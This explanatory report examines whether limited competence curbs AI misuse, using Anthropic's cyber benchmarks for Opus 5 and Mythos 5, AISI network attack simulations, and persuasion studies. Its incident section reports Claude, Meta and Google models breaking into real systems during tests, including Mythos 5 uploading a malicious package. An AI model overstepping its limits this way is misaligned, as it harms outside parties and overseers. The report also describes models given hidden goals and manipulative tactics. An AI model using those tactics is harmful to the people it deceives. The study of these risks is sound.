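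Stolen data can replace skill at persuasion, because an attacker with a working password does not need to persuade anyone. Criminals now collect and sell stolen credentials, so ransomware groups can buy access and spend their time on what they do inside the network. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon DBIR*, the head of the security company Enzoic cites Verizon's finding that 73% of ransomware victims had suffered a leak of credentials in the previous year. He also says that stolen credentials were used at some stage in 39% of all breaches and were the first step in a third of those. The 73% would be stronger evidence with a comparison group, because many organisations that avoided ransomware must have had leaks too.

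### Defences as the main limit on harm

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the main defences against misuse must be outside the model, in the places where attackers use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason is that a task's harmfulness depends on its context. A phishing campaign may require reading public profiles, choosing people to contact and writing a convincing email, and marketing departments do the same things every day. The model that writes the email lacks the context to distinguish phishing from marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor compare trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They would rely on filters that catch suspicious email, browsers that block malicious sites, operating systems that prevent unauthorised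 access, and staff training.

This is a strong argument against relying on refusals. It applies less directly to a missing skill, because a model that can't write a convincing email can't write one for a fraudster, whatever the context. But removing a skill also takes it away from marketers and defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if developers make models useless at finding software faults, the people who protect important systems will lose a valuable tool, while determined attackers can train their own models.

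The history of security software supports this view to some extent. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that fuzzers and similar programs, which anyone can download, have for years searched for faults on a scale no person could match. These programs became mainly defensive tools because defenders have better access to their own systems and can fix the faults they find. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was rougher, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

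Kapoor and Narayanan favour building resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, over restricting access to powerful models. They estimate that the most capable openly available models are only months behind the best private ones. If so, a restriction would delay access by a few months, and anyone who relied on it alone would be unprepared when it failed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience "the most neglected component today" of the defences against AI risks and want it to become central.

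If attackers can replace a technical break-in with a phone call, they can get round a company that has repaired all its software but lets staff reset passwords over the phone. Other protections work however the attacker got in. Good backups limit the damage from ransomware, and strict limits on each account reduce what an intruder can reach. In Verizon's data, 69% of ransomware victims did not pay, but a ransom may be only a small part of the cost. Jaguar Land Rover's direct losses from a cyberattack in 2025 exceeded $260 million, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*.

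Martin quotes the NCSC saying that good security practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen from attackers using AI agents. These attacks are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. Two OpenAI models took over AISI's hardest simulated network, but an NCSC official said this was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

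But many organisations don't take the simple measures. The US government keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. Help Net Security reports that the 13,000 organisations in Verizon's data completely fixed only 26% of the listed vulnerabilities that affected them, down from 38% a year earlier. It also reports that the median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. Rapid7 found that attackers begin to exploit serious vulnerabilities after an average of three days. The Verizon and Rapid7 figures come from different samples, but they suggest that a typical organisation is exposed for more than a month.

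The newest AI systems can't have caused this decline, because Verizon acknowledges in *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point* (2026) that its data predate them. Organisations had many more serious vulnerabilities to deal with, and AI is now finding more. David Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. Resilience is the best limit on harm where it exists, but much of it has yet to be built.

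### Where expertise is scarce

The main objection to this view is that some skills are hard to replace, so a model that supplies one can change what attackers are able to do. Attackers can buy tools and stolen passwords cheaply, but few people can find a new fault in well-tested software.

Suppose a criminal group has one specialist who can prepare 10 difficult attacks a year, and enough other members to carry out 200. (The numbers are invented.) The smaller number sets the limit:

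attacks per year = min(10, 200) = 10

A model that can do the specialist's work raises the limit to 200, while one that only doubles what the other members can do leaves it unchanged. A group that looks for computers with default passwords needs no specialist. It lacks cheap labour instead, which a mediocre model with good supporting software can provide.

There is some evidence that the newest models have eased a shortage of experts. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities reported at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no new types of fault. The increase may partly reflect people searching harder after the announcement, and much of the searching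 was defensive. But fuzzers and other tools had been available for years without producing a similar increase.

The NCSC expects attackers to use AI more to expand familiar methods than to find new vulnerabilities. But Boston 25 News notes that a week before the agency published that forecast, governments and companies were rushing to install updates because AI had helped find two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of websites depend on. An organisation with excellent security habits can still be vulnerable to a flaw that nobody has fixed, and it then has to rely on detecting the intruder and limiting the damage.

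Expertise is probably less often scarce in manipulation. *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, an older post on Kapoor and Narayanan's website, argued that generative AI gives people who spread disinformation "a cost reduction, not new capabilities". That is plausible for a government that already employs writers, but less so for a fraudster who doesn't speak the victim's language, because almost any chatbot can now supply the fluent conversation that the fraudster couldn't.

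## How well models hack when security tasks are left out of their training

Anthropic says it left security tasks out of the training of several recent models. Their results are the closest to a direct test of the competence limit in computer security, because they can be compared with those of Claude Mythos 5, a model so good at hacking that Anthropic offers it only to vetted partners. If leaving out a subject reliably limited a model's skill in it, the other models should stay far below Mythos 5 at hacking even as they get better at programming and other work.

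### Where Mythos Preview's skill came from

The question arose in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared it with an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, at exploiting faults in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced one 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to look for serious faults overnight, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

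Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train" the model to do this. They attribute the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model much better at fixing faults.

Direct training on attacks would explain the jump in Mythos Preview's hacking ability at least as well. Hacking suits reinforcement learning because a program can check whether an attack has worked, and open-source software provides almost unlimited targets for practice. A company that already trains models to program on simulated computers has most of what it needs for this training. Targeted training also tends to produce a sudden jump in one skill and smaller gains elsewhere, which roughly matches the model's results.

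Anthropic knows what it trained the model on, so its denial deserves more weight than an argument from plausibility. But the denial is fairly narrow, because a company could train a model to fix security flaws, or to get around obstacles on a simulated computer, without "explicitly" training it to attack anything.

Epoch AI's review of the public evidence describes two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, an early copy saved during training and the one Anthropic gave to partners in April. The early copy was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at security tasks, and the April version was much better. Two copies of one model normally have the same size, so the extra skill probably came from further training. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether that training involved security.

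The size of the jump is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in building exploits, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 is three months, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals overlap, so Mythos Preview may have been less exceptional than it looked.

GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated corporate attack in three of ten attempts, so a second company could evidently build a model with much of this skill. AISI considered whether hacking skill is a by-product of general progress. If it is, new general-purpose models should keep getting better at hacking, whether or not their developers want them to. Anthropic's later models can be used to test this prediction.

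### Opus 5 against Mythos 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, describes the model's abilities and risks. It states that the company did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* makes a stronger claim, that the company "intentionally avoided" such training for both Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic also says it did not deliberately train Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, on these tasks.

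Anthropic has disclosed less about Mythos 5. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model lists general sources of training data, such as public web pages and text written by other models. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it trained the model on security tasks, either there, in the card's discussion of cyber skill, or in the launch announcement.

Anthropic compared the models on four main tests, with all safeguards turned off:

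- **OSS-Fuzz** uses about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects, taken from the Google service of the same name. The model receives a program with its known faults repaired and has to find a new one without hints. It scores 0.2 for causing a crash that corrupts memory, and up to 1.0 for taking control of what the program does next.
- **Firefox 147** supplies 50 groups of known crashes in an old version of the browser. The model has to turn one into an exploit that can read and copy a secret. It makes five attempts for each group, or 250 in all, and gets half marks for partial control.
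- **ExploitBench** uses 41 known faults in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. It divides the work of building an exploit into 16 achievements, so a model gets credit for incomplete work.
- **CyScenarioBench**, made by the security company Irregular, tests whole operations. Anthropic used nine scenarios, in which a model has to plan, choose between routes and recover from mistakes.

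The last column of the table shows how much of the distance between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 the newer Opus model covered:

share of gap closed = (Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) / (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8)

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any fault found | 38.5% or 61.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 97–99% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
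| Firefox 147, attempts with a complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench, scenarios completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

Anthropic has published two conflicting OSS-Fuzz figures for Opus 4.8. The Opus 5 card and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 both report that Opus 4.8 found faults in 38.5% of targets, while the cards for Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 give 61.5%. The two figures add up to 100%, so one of them is probably the failure rate. The higher figure is more plausible as the success rate, because Anthropic describes Sonnet 5, which found faults in 54.5% of targets, as slightly less capable than Opus 4.8 on this test. Opus 5 nearly caught up with Mythos 5 either way, but if the higher figure is correct, it improved on Opus 4.8 by about 18 percentage points instead of 41.

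A fifth test, ExploitGym, gives models 869 known faults in a wider range of software. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5's results when each had two hours per fault. But each model judged whether its own exploits had used the intended fault, so this result is less reliable than if an independent judge had checked them.

### A gap in exploitation, and how quickly it narrowed

Opus 5 finds faults about as well as Mythos 5 but is much worse at exploiting them. The Firefox results show where it falls behind, because a complete exploit there requires partial control first:

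chance of a complete exploit = chance of partial control × chance of completing the exploit from there

- Opus 4.8: 0.688 × 0.13 ≈ 0.09
- Opus 5: 0.872 × 0.60 ≈ 0.52
- Mythos 5: 0.900 × 0.98 ≈ 0.88

Opus 5 gains partial control almost as often as Mythos 5, but then fails to finish about 40% of the time, while Mythos 5 almost always finishes. This fits the idea that building exploits takes more specialised technique than finding faults.

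General ability alone doesn't explain the difference. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 beat every other model on one leading programming benchmark and tripled the next-best score on a test of unfamiliar problems. If exploitation depended only on the general factor discussed in "The view that general ability supplies the missing skill", a model with those results should not be so far behind. Something specific to security, possibly the missing training, seems to have held it back.

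Leaving security tasks out of training did not hold the model back for long. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May, and eight weeks later Opus 5 closed more than half of the Firefox gap. The rate of complete Firefox exploits rose from 1.2% for Opus 4.7 to 8.8% for Opus 4.8 and 52.4% for Opus 5. The first figure may be unusually low because Anthropic had tried to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber skill (see "Whether a skill can be removed from a model and kept out"). Even so, the rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is very large for a skill that Anthropic was trying not to teach.

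With reminders to keep trying, Opus 5 also caught up with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, averaging 10.14 of the 16 achievements compared with 9.90, but it remained behind on Firefox, at 52.4% to 70.8%. In May, Cheng and colleagues had predicted that models at the level of Mythos Preview would become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, had the underlying skill less than three weeks later, and Opus 5 followed in July, although safeguards stopped ordinary users from using Fable 5 to build exploits.

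If Anthropic's statements about Opus 5 are accurate, its score shows that a model can reach roughly Mythos Preview's level on ExploitBench without deliberate security training. Anthropic's disputed explanation of Mythos Preview's origins is therefore credible, although the company could still have trained that model differently from Opus 5.

The remaining gap protects a target less when an attacker can practise. Someone who has a copy of a program can let a model try again after each failure without alerting anyone. If attempts were independent, three attempts by Opus 5 on the Firefox test would produce at least one exploit about as often as one attempt by Mythos 5:

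1 − (1 − 0.524)³ ≈ 0.89

Opus 5 also costs half as much per token. In practice, attempts on the same fault are not independent, so retrying helps less than this. The OSS-Fuzz result is better evidence of lasting protection because it covers hundreds of different starting points, and Opus 5 built complete exploits for only 4 of them. But those counts are small, and if the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 13 would still occur about 5% of the time.

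Sonnet 5 is better evidence that narrow competence limits misuse. It did not build a complete exploit on OSS-Fuzz, Firefox or ExploitBench, and it completed only 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench scenarios. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce a known fault from a description, its success rate was 52.7%, down from 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Progress in other areas therefore does not improve every security skill. Leaving out security tasks may work reasonably well for a model of moderate ability, but developers keep making models more capable.

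Anthropic released Opus 5 with classifiers similar to those on Fable 5, rather than relying on the model's lack of security training. These classifiers are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. They let anyone search source code for faults but block most users from building exploits. With its default safeguards on, Sonnet 5 scored zero on OSS-Fuzz, CyberGym and Firefox. For most users, these blocks limit hacking more than the models' missing skill does.

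### Why Opus 5 did as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's networks

AISI also tested an early version of Opus 5, and Anthropic reproduces AISI's findings in the system card. Unlike Anthropic, AISI concluded that Opus 5 and Mythos 5 performed similarly. AISI ran the tests on three simulated networks and gave the model up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

On "The Last Ones", the 32-step corporate attack, Opus 5 succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts, while Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview each succeeded in 6 of 10. This difference is too small to show that Opus 5 is better. If two models each had a 70% chance of success on every attempt, their results would differ by at least two successes nearly half the time.

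Opus 5 is weaker at a skill that the attack in this simulation doesn't depend on much, so one of the four conditions for a competence limit isn't met. AISI builds its networks with weaknesses that are common in real organisations, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. The model has to find these weaknesses and link them into a route through the network, which takes planning and persistence, but it doesn't have to invent a difficult exploit for a modern browser.

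CyScenarioBench complicates this explanation, because it also tests long operations and Mythos 5 did clearly better on it. One difference is that the benchmark's networks include defensive monitoring that responds to the attack and simulated employees with varying knowledge of security, and Mythos 5 may cope better with such obstacles. The result may also depend heavily on which nine scenarios Anthropic chose.

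A harder AISI network, "Doing Life", adds some basic protections, including antivirus software on every computer. No model had completed all 23 steps. Opus 5 reached step 22, one further than any earlier model, but on average it completed fewer steps than either Mythos model. On "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, Mythos Preview had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and no other model had succeeded. Opus 5 completed more steps there on average than Mythos 5, but AISI drew no strong conclusion about attacks on industrial equipment.

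AISI judged that Opus 5 can attack a small business network with weak security once it has access. This is a serious ability for a model whose developer avoided teaching it to hack. But it is limited, because the attacker must first get in, and many organisations are larger or better protected.

### Other explanations for the results

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may differ in many ways besides their training on security tasks. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic has not disclosed Mythos 5's parameter count, architecture, training data or training methods. The comparison would be much cleaner if Anthropic had trained two copies of one model and left security tasks out of only one.

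Mythos 5 could be larger than Opus 5, and a larger model might be better at exploitation even if neither had practised it. Mythos 5 costs $10 per million input tokens, compared with $5 for Opus 5, which is weak evidence that it takes more computation to run. But Opus 5 matches or beats Mythos 5 on much other technical work, so to explain the gap, extra size would have to help with exploitation in particular.

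The uncertainty about Mythos 5's training matters even more. If Anthropic trained it on attacks, some of the gap comes from Opus 5's lack of that training. If not, the comparison doesn't test the effect of leaving out security tasks, because neither model had them. Anthropic's best hacking model would then have acquired its skill entirely from other training, which would be stronger evidence against the competence limit than the gap is for it.

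It is also unclear what Anthropic counts as a security task, and a company can leave out exercises labelled as hacking but still include much of what they teach. Ordinary programming practice includes fixing crashes, which often requires working out which input caused the crash. Opus 5 also learned partly from text written by other models, which could have passed on some of their security knowledge.

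Opus 5 was almost certainly trained on a lot of writing about hacking, too. Its training data included public web pages, and Anthropic gives its knowledge cutoff as May 2026. Anthropic says it cleaned and filtered the data but doesn't mention removing writing about security. The results therefore apply to a model that may have learned about hacking from text without practicing on security tasks. They can't show how well a model would hack if its developer had also removed that text.

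Some of the scores could also come from memory. The Firefox and ExploitBench faults were already known and fixed, and Opus 5's training data may include discussions of them. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that testing on known faults makes it hard to tell a new ability from a remembered answer, which is one reason they had Mythos Preview look for undiscovered faults. Memory is less likely to help on OSS-Fuzz, because the model has to find a fault in software whose known faults have been fixed.

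Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, and its choices affect the scores. Epoch AI lists CyScenarioBench scores from June of 36.7% for Mythos 5 and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. A month later, Anthropic reported 47.0% and 24.4% on its nine scenarios. The ranking was the same, but the change shows that a score such as 33.7% depends on which tasks were selected. Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting Opus 5 as safe enough for general release, so it had little reason to exaggerate the model's cyber skill. That makes the evidence of strong skill more convincing.

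### Active defenders and real systems

In AISI's networks, software records suspicious activity, but no defenders respond to it. The model also starts inside the network with a clear objective, so it does not have to choose a victim or find a way in.

A defender who responds could make a long attack much harder. Suppose that each of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones" had a 5% chance of raising an alarm, and that defenders stopped the attack whenever this happened. (The 5% is invented.) The chance of finishing without an alarm would be

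0.95³² ≈ 19%

A model that would otherwise succeed 80% of the time would then succeed about 15% of the time. However, some limits of the tests make the models look less capable than they could be in a real attack. AISI thinks a larger token budget would probably improve their results, and a real attacker could guide the model or give it better tools.

Incidents reported in the summer of 2026 showed that models could break into real systems, not only simulated ones. Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies'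 systems during tests.

Nobody had planted the weaknesses in those systems for the models to find, so the incidents are good evidence that the skill is useful outside a cyber range. They do not establish a success rate, because that would require the number of failed attempts. They are also little evidence about the effect of leaving out security tasks, since Anthropic has not said whether Mythos 5 was trained on them.

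The incidents show how skill can cause harm that nobody intended. Anthropic concluded that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted signs that their surroundings were real, though it found no attempt to hide their actions. An equally willing but less skilled model might have failed to get in. Limited skill would have been useful protection here because there was no attacker to supply what the model lacked.

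## Whether persuading people requires understanding them

A language model can hardly avoid learning about people from its training text, so researchers can't easily test one that knows nothing about them. They can instead find a model that is bad at working out what people think and measure how often it persuades them.

### A game of telling and withholding

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) did this with o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2025, in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. They avoided the standard tests of theory of mind, such as asking where a girl will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away. A model can answer by applying the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without representing anyone's beliefs.

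Instead they used a game called MindGames, in which a persuader and a target exchange messages about three proposals, such as three policies on AI. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't change each of three things, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the target to choose proposal A. The target knows only five and at first prefers proposal C.

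Revealing two of the nine facts would persuade the target to prefer A, but revealing two others would make another proposal look better, so a persuader who reveals everything loses. In one example, the persuader should reveal that A speeds up development and that C makes models less safe, but not that B speeds up development and raises public trust.

Guessing rarely works. If a persuader picks a fact at random n times, possibly repeating some, the chance of winning is

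P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of never picking either harmful fact. The bracketed factor is the chance of picking both helpful facts from the other seven. The result is highest at six picks, at 7.5%.

In the first experiment, the target was a program that always chose the proposal that best fitted its assigned values, given the information it had. It answered questions truthfully but gave no information unless asked, and rhetoric had no effect on it. The persuader could see the target's information and values in some games but had to ask about them in others. In the later experiments, the targets were people.

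| Target | Hidden: o3 won | Hidden: people won | Revealed: o3 won | Revealed: people won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People acting on assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People acting on their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Each figure in the first row comes from about 200 games. When the target program's knowledge and values were hidden, o3 asked fewer questions than human persuaders did (4.7 per game, compared with 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3, compared with 2.5). It did no better than chance. By the formula, five random picks would win 7.4% of games, which is close to o3's result. But o3 easily beat people when it could see the target's knowledge and values. It could work out which facts would help once it had this information, but it was bad at finding the information out itself.

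Moore and colleagues think that people understand beliefs and desires as causes of behavior, while o3 relies on learned associations. They acknowledge that o3 may instead have had trouble planning over several steps or keeping track of what it had learned. It may also have learned from ordinary conversations to expect more help than the program gave. Another model, GPT-4o, sorted the persuaders' messages into questions and disclosures, and its mistakes could have affected the results. And o3 is 20 months old, so newer models may not share its weakness.

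### The same model against people

In the second experiment, people played the target. Moore and colleagues assigned them values and paid them a bonus for choosing the proposal that best served those values. When the target's knowledge and values were hidden from the persuader, the model now won 51% of games, although it asked only 0.4 questions per game. Human persuaders won 34%. The model's 17-point lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.103), and with only 43 and 44 games in the two groups, its margin of error is about 20 points. The model's lead was significant when the target's knowledge and values were revealed.

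In the third experiment, the targets acted on their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. Persuaders could therefore also try to change what the targets cared about. o3 seems to have tried this in one conversation by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems. In the hidden games, o3 had only a small, non-significant lead, but it had a large lead in the others.

These figures exclude about half of the games in the second experiment (182 of 366) and most of those in the third (224 of 370). Moore and colleagues excluded a completed game if the target's first choice, before any messages, did not match the target's values. The 94% in the table is 17 wins in the 18 games that remained from an original 83. When the researchers put the excluded games back, o3 still significantly outperformed people in the revealed games, but it no longer did significantly better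 in those games than in the hidden ones. The third experiment is therefore weak evidence that seeing people's values helped o3.

o3 also didn't win only by tricking people. Moore and colleagues worked out what the program from the first experiment would have chosen after each conversation in the second. It would have chosen the proposal o3 argued for in only 2% of the hidden games. But the human targets almost never made a worse choice than the program would have, and in 19% of games they made a better one. When two proposals were equally good, the program stuck with its earlier preference, while a person could do the persuader a favor without ending up worse off. The 7.5% benchmark applies only to the program, and no group of human targets played without a persuader, so it is unclear how many people would have changed their minds anyway.

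The experiments are still good evidence that a low theory-of-mind score doesn't prove a model can't persuade. Asking little and saying a lot failed against the program but worked on people. Human persuaders also asked few questions when their targets were human, so ordinary persuasion may not require much theory of mind. But o3 had learned about people from human writing, and it used information about the target's values very well when it had it. A system with no knowledge of people might have failed in all three experiments.

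Understanding probably matters more when the target is on guard. Moore and colleagues expect humans to be better than models like o3 at persuading people who weigh arguments carefully, but they have not tested this. A finance officer who tells strangers nothing is more like the program than like a cooperative volunteer.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

If o3 didn't win by finding out what people thought, something else must have made its messages persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what makes chatbots persuasive. It involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of people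 who had no persuasive conversation.

| Change to the chatbot | Effect without the change | Added effect |
|---|---|---|
| Telling it to argue with facts and evidence | 8.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Selecting its most persuasive replies, open models | 7.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Selecting its most persuasive replies, leading companies' models | 9.8 points | 0.6 points |
| Ten times as much training computation (predicted) | 10.6 points | 1.6 points |
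| Giving it information about the participant | 8.5 points | 0.4 points |

The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate successful conversations had almost no effect.

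Hackenburg says in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that developers can fine-tune very small models to be as persuasive as massive ones. But the reward model that selected the small model's replies was a version of GPT-4o, so the small model had a lot of help. Like the systems that learned to steer choices by trial and error, the reward model had learned something about people from feedback, in this case which replies change their minds.

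Training after the main phase can affect a model's persuasiveness more than its size does. Two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained differently after that phase were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. The researchers predicted a slightly smaller gain, 3.2 points, from using 100 times as much computation to train a model.

Much of the chatbot's persuasiveness seemed to come from facts. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 more points of opinion change, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the chatbot versions tested. Two strategies based on psychology, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing relies on listening and sharing personal experiences.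 This evidence suggests that a chatbot's persuasiveness depends more on its knowledge of the subject than on its knowledge of how people think.

The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign that the inaccuracy itself made the model more persuasive. When they told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

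A later study casts doubt on whether arguing with facts generally makes models more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people, using college tuition for illegal immigrants and the minimum wage as topics. It reused the instruction to argue with facts and found no overall benefit. The instruction raised the share of people whom Claude Sonnet 4.5 won over from 17.4% to 20.3%, but lowered GPT-5's share from 20.4% to 11.0%. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with opinion change.

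Conversations in which the chatbot urged people to do something, such as sign a petition, had larger effects, but this may only be because models suggest action to people who already seem convinced. Different models probably persuade in different ways, so a developer could not make chatbots unpersuasive just by restricting their use of facts.

Chatbots also persuaded people more than campaign advertisements did. In the immigration experiment, conversations increased support by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a video of a person making the case. The chatbots had an advantage, because the video lasted at most a minute and viewers could not argue with it.

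Chen and colleagues conclude that general progress in AI is making models much more persuasive, but in their own results persuasiveness is only loosely related to general ability. According to its developer, Grok 4 answered 50.7% of the questions correctly on a very hard academic exam, about twice o3's score, yet it was usually the least persuasive model Chen and colleagues tested.

### Whether it helps to know the listener

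In 2024 Sandra Matz and colleagues had a model based on GPT-3, an early language model, write messages that matched readers' psychological profiles. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, these messages were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. But the generic messages also had some effect, so a model that couldn't tailor its messages wouldn't necessarily be a poor manipulator. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most later studies have also used generic messages, and calls personalisation understudied.

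In a 2025 study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, people debated either GPT-4 or another person. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites it as evidence that personalisation increases the odds of persuasion by 81.2%, which would raise a 50% chance to 64%. But *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes the figure as comparing GPT-4 with demographic information to human debaters. If so, the 81.2% includes any advantage GPT-4 had over people without that information, and can't show how much tailoring adds.

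Wei and colleagues tested a more intrusive kind of tailoring. They gave 24 people virtual-reality headsets that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. In two of these, the chatbot received the measurements and instructions to work out the person's state and adapt its tone. People moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations where it had the measurements (53%) and in 12 of 46 where it did not (26%). On average, opinions shifted 0.57 points more on a seven-point scale when the chatbot had the measurements (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07).

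This is the best recent evidence for tailoring, but the experiment doesn't show that the chatbot understood anyone's feelings. Turning the sensing off also removed the instructions to adapt, so the instructions may have produced some or all of the effect. The researchers did not check whether the chatbot judged people's emotions correctly. With sensing on, the chatbot also asked fewer questions and made more direct statements, and that style might be more persuasive in itself.

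The much larger study of British adults found that personal information made persuasion slightly more effective. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using it, including training a reward model on participants' age, gender, politics and stated reasons for their views. On average, personal information added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, or about 5%, and no method added more than one point.

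That result measures only the value of a profile. Even without one, a chatbot can read each reply and answer the objections in it. The experiment therefore shows that collecting extra data on voters helped the persuader little, at least on political questions, but it doesn't show that a chatbot would do equally well if it couldn't understand the replies.

### Manipulative tactics and their success

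Political argument with facts can be honest, so a persuasive model is not necessarily good at manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure manipulation more directly in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, all using one model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

The studies covered public policy, investments and food supplements. In the investment task, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. They then discussed the choice with the model, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one fund. Afterwards they chose again and could stake part of a small bonus on their decision. A comparison group read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to the model. The researchers told some versions of the model to use manipulative tactics, and told others to pursue the hidden goal without deceiving anyone.

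Another AI model checked the public-policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the first model had been told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had not.

More frequent manipulation seldom made persuasion more successful. The researchers measured four outcomes in each subject, such as whether people reversed their opinion or committed money. They report that the instruction to manipulate clearly helped with only two of the 12 outcomes, strengthening people's existing views on investments and reversing their views on supplements. In public policy, where the tactics became more than three times as common, the instruction made no significant difference to any outcome.

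One reason may be that some tactics backfire. Appeals to fear or guilt were among the most common tactics, but conversations that included them were less likely to change people's beliefs. Beliefs were more likely to change in conversations that included attacks on an opposing group or attempts to create doubt about the world. But these are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

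Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor way to judge whether limited competence keeps a model from manipulating people, because a model's effectiveness may not depend on how often it uses them. The measure of success is also imperfect because it counts every change of belief, including those that came from sound arguments.

### Whether skill carries over between subjects

Gemini 3 Pro was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements. Helen King (2026) concludes in DeepMind's announcement of the research, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, that "success in one domain does not predict success in another". If this were true of models in general, a developer might be able to build one that could persuade people about politics but not money.

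The studies can't establish this, because they tested only one model. Suppose three hypothetical models persuade 40%, 60% and 80% of people about investments, and 10%, 20% and 30% about health. Every model does much worse on health, but the models rank in the same order on both topics. Someone who tested only the first model would see a drop from 40% to 10% and could not tell whether the two skills rise together across models.

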